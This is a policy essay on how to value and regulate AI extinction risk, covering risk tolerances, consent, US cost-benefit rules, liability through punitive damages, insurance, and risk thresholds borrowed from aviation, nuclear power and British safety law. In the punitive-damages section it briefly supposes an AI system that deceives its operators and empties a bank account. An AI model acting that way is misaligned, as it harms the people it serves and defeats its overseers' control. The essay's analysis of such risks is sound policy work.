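Bostrom's point about inequality has some force. In the gamble, everyone lives or everyone dies, so nobody dies to lengthen someone else's life, as people would in the mass killing. The distinction between killing and allowing deaths might excuse a government that declines to ban AI, but it is less help to a company that develops and launches a system, because launching it is an act.

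With this answer, he also concedes something to critics of cost-benefit analysis. If two choices with identical life expectancies can differ morally, a gain in life expectancy isn't enough to show that a launch is permissible.

### How much risk people say they would accept

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of AI wiping out humanity that a person would accept. According to Häggström, Aaronson puts his own at 2%, because AI might also save people from other dangers. With eight billion people, a 2% risk is 160 million expected deaths. Häggström won't give his own number, but says it is well below the present risk, which he judges to be at least 10%.

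He also warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If GPT-5 is allowed a 2% risk, then GPT-6 and each new version of Claude and Gemini would be too, and after 35 releases at that level extinction would be more likely than not. To keep the total risk within 2% over all 35, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

Smith reports that Altman once put the chance of extinction from AI at about 2%, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has repeatedly given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Their companies have kept developing AI, but this doesn't show that either man thinks such a risk is acceptable compared with having no AI. Smith thinks the companies continue mainly because each expects a rival to build superintelligence if it doesn't. If a careful company lowered the total risk by joining the race, it could justify its decision to the people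 it endangers. But every company can claim to be the careful one, and the people at risk have no say in which claims are believed.

The polls of researchers and voters don't measure how much risk the public would accept. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might accept it, or might want a ban even if it were only 0.1%.

A useful survey would describe the benefits of AI, what happens without it and the option of a delay, and then ask what risk people would accept, from one in a million up to 50%. Some people would probably answer "none", and researchers would need to check whether they meant it, for example by asking about the risks they already accept from nuclear weapons. Häggström expects that an enthusiast for early launch might dismiss such answers by saying that people are confused about what they really want. He calls that paternalism, and objects to it when pursuing a longer life means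 accepting a high chance that everyone dies.

### Putting consent into the analysis

An analyst could use willingness to accept (WTA) instead of WTP, so that the risk a developer adds is valued at what people would have to be paid to accept it. The choice makes a large difference for large risks. But an average WTA is still a hypothetical price, and it hides the people who would refuse it. If even one person would refuse every sum, and the analyst takes that refusal literally, the total cost is infinite and that person again has a veto.

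A fixed limit rules out risks above a certain size, whatever the gains, and cost-benefit analysis is used to choose among the options below it. Without a limit, a huge promised benefit could justify any risk. The limit would have to cover all developers together to avoid the problem of repeated releases, and someone with authority over them would have to set it.

Regulators could also leave the monetary total unchanged and test for consent separately. *Ethical risk for AI* sorts people by whether they decide about a risk, benefit from it or bear it, and Waisman would also ask whether the people at risk pay for making the activity safer. For an AI launch, a few executives and officials decide, investors and customers benefit first, and everyone bears the risk. Sunstein, who defends the existing method, argues that direct inquiries into welfare and distribution are difficult, so regulators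 should generally rely on willingness to pay and adjust for welfare and distribution only in compelling cases. A risk to everyone alive is about as compelling as a case can be, and finding out who decided and who could refuse takes much less data than those inquiries.

American law already sets cost-benefit analysis aside in some cases. The EPA's 2015 rule on power-plant pollution had estimated costs of about $480 million a year and benefits of $463 million, by the middle estimate. The agency adopted it anyway because the Clean Water Act required it to set limits by other standards, such as the best available technology that is economically achievable. Waisman favours a similar approach, reducing risks as far as possible without threatening the industry's survival.

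That approach would be awkward for AI, since the surest way to avoid extinction may be to stop building the most capable systems, which could put some companies out of business. Parts of the Clean Air Act go further and require a safe level of pollution whatever it costs the industry. An equivalent rule for extinction risk would protect people who never agreed to the risk, but it could also deny the sick a treatment they would have chosen.

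## Using the result in regulation, liability and safety thresholds

American law doesn't require a company to show that an AI system's benefits exceed its risks before launching it. Federal agencies must compare costs and benefits when they write major regulations, and a court could use similar figures to set damages after an accident. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power also set numerical limits on risk, mostly without putting a dollar value on deaths. The people who write AI laws and company safety policies have borrowed little from these practices.

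### When an American agency has to compare costs and benefits

The duty comes mainly from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. The order covers agencies, not Congress or state legislatures. Agencies send their significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). A rule counts as economically significant if it affects the economy by $100 million or more a year, according to OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026). The $100 billion safety rule in the break-even example is 1,000 times that threshold.

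OMB's current instructions for these analyses, Circular A-4, date from 2003. The Biden administration issued a revision in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. OMB withdrew it in February 2025, so it covered those other final rules for only about a month.

| Question | 2003 version, in force | 2023 revision, withdrawn |
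|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 3% and 7% | 2%, falling to 1.1% for effects in 2164–2172 |
| People abroad | Outside the main total, with effects on them reported separately | In the main total in some cases |
| Rich and poor | A separate description of who gains and loses | Distributional weights allowed |

An AI rule that costs money now and prevents deaths 20 years later would have to prevent 2.6 times as many deaths to pass at a 7% discount rate as at 2% (rates from National Law Review). OMB's 2023 default counted a dollar about seven times as much for someone on $20,000 as for someone on $80,000. A project that gives each richer person $5,000 and takes $2,000 from each poorer one would fail under that default. It would pass under OMB's 2003 version, with a note describing who loses. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compares the two versions section by section.

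The 2003 circular has no special method for catastrophes, but it calls for a break-even analysis when important benefits have no monetary estimate. An agency writing an AI rule today could therefore use that method without a change in the guidance.

Agencies also face a limit on costs that applies whatever the analysis concludes. The White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025), which ordered the return to the 2003 circular, requires agencies to identify at least ten rules for repeal whenever they issue a new one and to offset the new rule's costs by eliminating existing ones. OMB also gives each agency a yearly allowance for added costs. This budget doesn't count the deaths a rule prevents, so if an AI rule cost companies $1 billion a year, the agency would need to find $1 billion of savings elsewhere even if the rule saved 10,000 lives. The order exempts rules on military, national-security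 and foreign-affairs functions, and OMB's director can exempt others. A government that wanted to regulate AI could probably use one of those exemptions, and might then avoid the full cost-benefit analysis as well.

### Benefits without a dollar value

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, so it no longer applies a VSL to them, though no American agency has announced a lower VSL this year. The EPA said it would keep quantifying emissions until it was "confident enough in the modeling" to value the effects, ABC News (2026) reported. Lee Zeldin, the EPA's administrator, answered critics by saying the agency would still consider lives saved. Mother Jones disputes this, reporting that the EPA no longer estimates how many deaths its rules avert and has since left health effects out of decisions on vehicles, power plants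 and wood products.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's use of the VSL, told Carrier Management (2026) that valuing expected lives saved at zero was unprecedented. He had also criticised the 2023 weights, so he has objected to policies from both parties. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* rebuts the agency's reasons point by point and concludes that the EPA has abandoned both its own guidelines and OMB's.

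When an analysis puts numbers only on costs, the cheapest option always has the best total, and that option is usually to have no rule. Trump administration officials claimed that ending greenhouse-gas standards for cars and trucks would save more than $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026) points out in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* that this figure includes none of the standards' benefits, and that by one of the EPA's own calculations, ending the standards could cost billions.

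The courts may limit the practice of leaving health benefits without a money value. When the EPA repealed its 2024 standards for mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, it counted the savings to industry but gave no money value to health. According to National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026), two challenges to the repeal reached the federal appeals court in Washington in March. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the EPA must consider cost when deciding whether to regulate these emissions, but it did not explain how to weigh the benefits. The challengers' best argument is probably the general rule that an agency may not ignore an important aspect of a problem, especially when it already has tools for measuring it.

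That argument would help less with AI, because agencies have no established tools for estimating how many deaths an AI rule prevents. But an agency can report what the rule would have to achieve to break even. A rule that costs $100 million a year breaks even if it averts ten deaths a year at $10 million each, or if it cuts the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people by 1 in 100,000. If the agency printed those two figures beside the cost, officials could at least see what they were rejecting. During the 2023 revision, a group of commenters wanted a prominent warning label on any analysis that left out some of a rule's benefits. OMB thought a label unnecessary but encouraged agencies to make such gaps clear.

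The mercury case also raises the question of whether to count side benefits. The EPA now argues that gains from cutting other pollutants shouldn't drive the decision. In 2023, OMB refused to separate a rule's main purpose from its other effects, on the ground that analysts can't reliably tell which purpose is the main one. The distinction could determine whether an AI rule is justified. A rule that made developers protect their models from theft might prevent enough ordinary cybercrime to cover its costs, even before counting any reduction in extinction risk. An agency that counted only the reduction in catastrophic risk would have to defend the rule on its least certain benefit.

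### What the assessments of AI laws counted

In its 2021 impact assessment for the proposed EU AI Act, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these costs come to between 5% and 9% of the system's price. Users would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission described the gains for safety and fundamental rights mostly in words and put no monetary value on averting a catastrophe.

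"High-risk" in the Act means uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The duties that deal with catastrophic risk apply to the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations, after the 2021 assessment, which therefore covers neither their costs nor their benefits. Stix and colleagues note that, under the accompanying code of practice, loss of control is a systemic risk that developers have to assess and reduce.

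American state laws have had even less analysis of this kind. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's appropriations committees examine a bill's cost to the state, which for this law is mainly administration and enforcement. They don't estimate how many deaths it might prevent. Similarly, the Congressional Budget Office estimates a bill's costs to companies but not its benefits to everyone else.

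SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. At a VSL of $10 million, 50 deaths are valued at $500 million, half the threshold for damage. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a tenth of the VSL. That might be enough to make a company file its reports, but it isn't based on the harm the reports are meant to prevent.

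According to Stix and colleagues, a federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control incidents. An official estimate would still be a judgment, but it would bring analysts closer to the probability they need and give agencies and courts a common figure to argue about.

### Damages for harms too large to pay

Liability could make a developer pay for risk without an agency writing a rule. Ordinary damages fail to do this for catastrophes because a company can't lose more than it owns. If it has $50 billion, a disaster that costs $10 trillion is no worse for its shareholders than one that costs $50 billion.

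Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that its developer can afford to pay for, the court should add punitive damages for the larger disaster the developer risked at the same time. He also proposed holding developers liable without proof of negligence and requiring them to carry insurance.

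The reasoning extends an older idea in the economics of law. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that if a wrongdoer gets caught only one time in four, damages should be four times the harm. A company that causes a catastrophe would never pay in full, so it has to pay in the cases where payment is possible. In its simplest form:

punitive damages = (q × L) / p

Here q is the chance of the catastrophe, L is the loss for which nobody could collect compensation, and p is the chance of an accident that the company can pay for.

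Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, almost none of which the company could pay. The expected unpaid loss is $100 million. To charge the company for that loss through the accident, which has only a 10% chance of happening, punitive damages would have to be $100 million / 10%, or $1 billion, on top of the $100 million in compensation.

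This changes what the company does beforehand. Suppose $40 million of extra testing would halve both risks. With ordinary damages, the testing would save the company an expected $5 million, so the company would skip it. With punitive damages, the testing would save an expected $55 million, so the company would do it.

The result depends on the accident having the same causes as the catastrophe. If the company could prevent the accident with a cheap fix that did nothing about the larger danger, a fixed $1 billion award would encourage that fix instead of work that reduced the danger. Weil would therefore concentrate punitive damages on the accidents most like the catastrophe. A system that deceives its operators and empties a bank account is a better candidate for them than one that misreads an X-ray.

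American courts would resist much of this. Judges usually allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil's proposal would require courts or a legislature to drop that condition. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and the award in the example is ten times the compensation. In 2007, it barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, a group that would include nearly everyone killed in an AI catastrophe.

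But courts have sometimes upheld punitive awards many times larger than the actual damages. In 1993, the Supreme Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. An appeals court later allowed a ratio of 37 against a motel that knowingly rented out rooms with bedbugs, since many such wrongs go unpunished. Both cases involved deliberate misconduct, though, and the potential harm was to the people suing or others like them.

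The probability is a harder problem than the ratio. If the injured party's expert put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 and the company's expert put it at one in a million, the award could be anything from $100 million to $10 billion, and a jury would have no accident record to help it choose. The formula also fails for extinction. The Extinction Bounties website values a one-in-a-million chance of extinction at $82 billion, which would bring the award for the same accident to $820 billion. No company could pay that. A legislature could avoid some of these difficulties by charging developers a fee in advance based on their systems' risk, but somebody would still have to estimate the risk.

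### What insurers can cover

Weil wants developers to carry insurance so that plaintiffs can collect more of the award. An insurer with money at stake would also have a reason to check the developer's safety work. But some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages. An insurance mandate would have to override that rule or require a different kind of coverage.

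Insurers also need a way to estimate losses. In the simplest model that Carpenter and colleagues take from insurance, total losses depend on how often events happen and how large each loss is. Car insurers can estimate both from thousands of claims, but no such record exists for frontier AI. Carpenter and colleagues propose that underwriters could still price written scenarios, though they say the aim isn't insurance for its own sake.

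A catastrophe may be uninsurable even when its risk is well estimated, because it hits everyone at once. Car accidents are mostly independent, so premiums from the many drivers who don't crash pay for the claims of the few who do. If one AI model runs in thousands of hospitals and banks, a single fault could lead them all to file claims at the same time.

Governments have dealt with this before by sharing the loss. The American terrorism programme reimburses insurers for most of their losses above a deductible, up to $100 billion a year. Under the Price–Anderson Act, nuclear operators buy private cover and contribute to a common fund after an accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, enough to compensate for about 1,600 deaths at $10 million each. The act also limits the operators' liability, which makes the industry insurable by leaving the worst outcomes with the public. A similar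 limit for AI would remove the incentive to prevent those outcomes, which Weil's formula is supposed to supply.

### How other industries set limits

Some regulators set a maximum risk directly, without asking what anyone would pay to avoid it. For large aircraft, American guidance requires that any system failure that could cause a catastrophe be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators based this limit on the accident record. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

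In 1986, America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' everyday risk of dying in an accident. For someone with a 5-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accidental death, that is an added risk of 1 in 2 million a year.

Britain's HSE combines limits with cost-benefit analysis.

| Yearly risk of death to a member of the public | What the HSE expects |
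|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Stop or reduce the risk, whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain |
| Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing further |

In the middle band, a company can't reject a safety measure merely because it costs slightly more than the value of preventing the deaths it would avert. The HSE may expect the company to spend several times the official £2.264 million per death prevented, with a higher multiple when the risk is near the upper limit. The HSE also treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

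A 10% chance of extinction is ten times the HSE's upper limit for the public if spread over a century, and 100 times the limit if spread over a decade. Most of the safety budgets and launch dates in the economic models therefore involve risks that British regulators wouldn't normally allow a factory to impose on its neighbours.

### Limits for frontier AI

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered how to transfer this practice in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They distinguish a risk threshold, the amount of risk that is too much, from a capability threshold, an ability that makes a system too dangerous without further safeguards. They think risk thresholds are better justified, but that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably enough to apply them directly. They advise choosing a risk threshold, using it to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly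 on the capability thresholds for decisions.

Suppose, for example, that a regulator allows AI to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack, and that 100 people a year would attempt one. The model may then raise each attacker's chance of success by no more than one in a million. No laboratory test can measure a change that small, but a developer can test whether novices with the model complete steps that novices without it can't, and add safeguards if they do. This capability threshold still depends on the guess that there would be 100 attackers, even though it doesn't include that number.

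Siméon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, argued in a 2025 framework that developers should state their risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, then derive warning signs and safeguards from it. A further step, borrowed from aviation, is to divide the total tolerated risk among all the systems that could cause a catastrophe. With ten developers, each would get a tenth of the allowance, or less if it planned several releases a year.

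The 2025 safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI did not compare expected deaths with expected benefits at any VSL. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but set no maximum probability for it. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used capability thresholds. xAI came closest to a numerical limit on risk, with a rule that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests, but that rule measures the model's behaviour, not anyone's chance of dying. Companies revise these policies often. The EU's code of practice asks them to justify the risks they accept but lets them choose the numerical limit.

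There is no agreement on how to set such a limit, and cost-benefit analysis gives widely varying answers. In Jones's simpler model, a first year of AI is worthwhile at any extinction risk below about 1.7%, which is 170 times the HSE's limit for the public. Other assumptions in the same literature give cutoffs from zero to above 90%. A limit that depends this much on the assumed curvature of utility wouldn't restrain anyone, and a company would have an interest in choosing the curvature that gave the loosest limit.

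People's lack of consent to the risk is a reason to set a fixed limit, which would not depend on the cost-benefit analysis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes roughly this approach, requiring adequate protection whatever the cost and weighing costs only for improvements beyond that. For AI, the main objection is that a limit on added risk leaves out the risks AI removes. If advanced AI would eliminate a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes but add a 0.05% chance of its own, a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 would forbid it even though it would halve the total risk. A regulator could limit total risk instead, but would then need to estimate the risk AI prevents, which is as hard as estimating the risk it causes.
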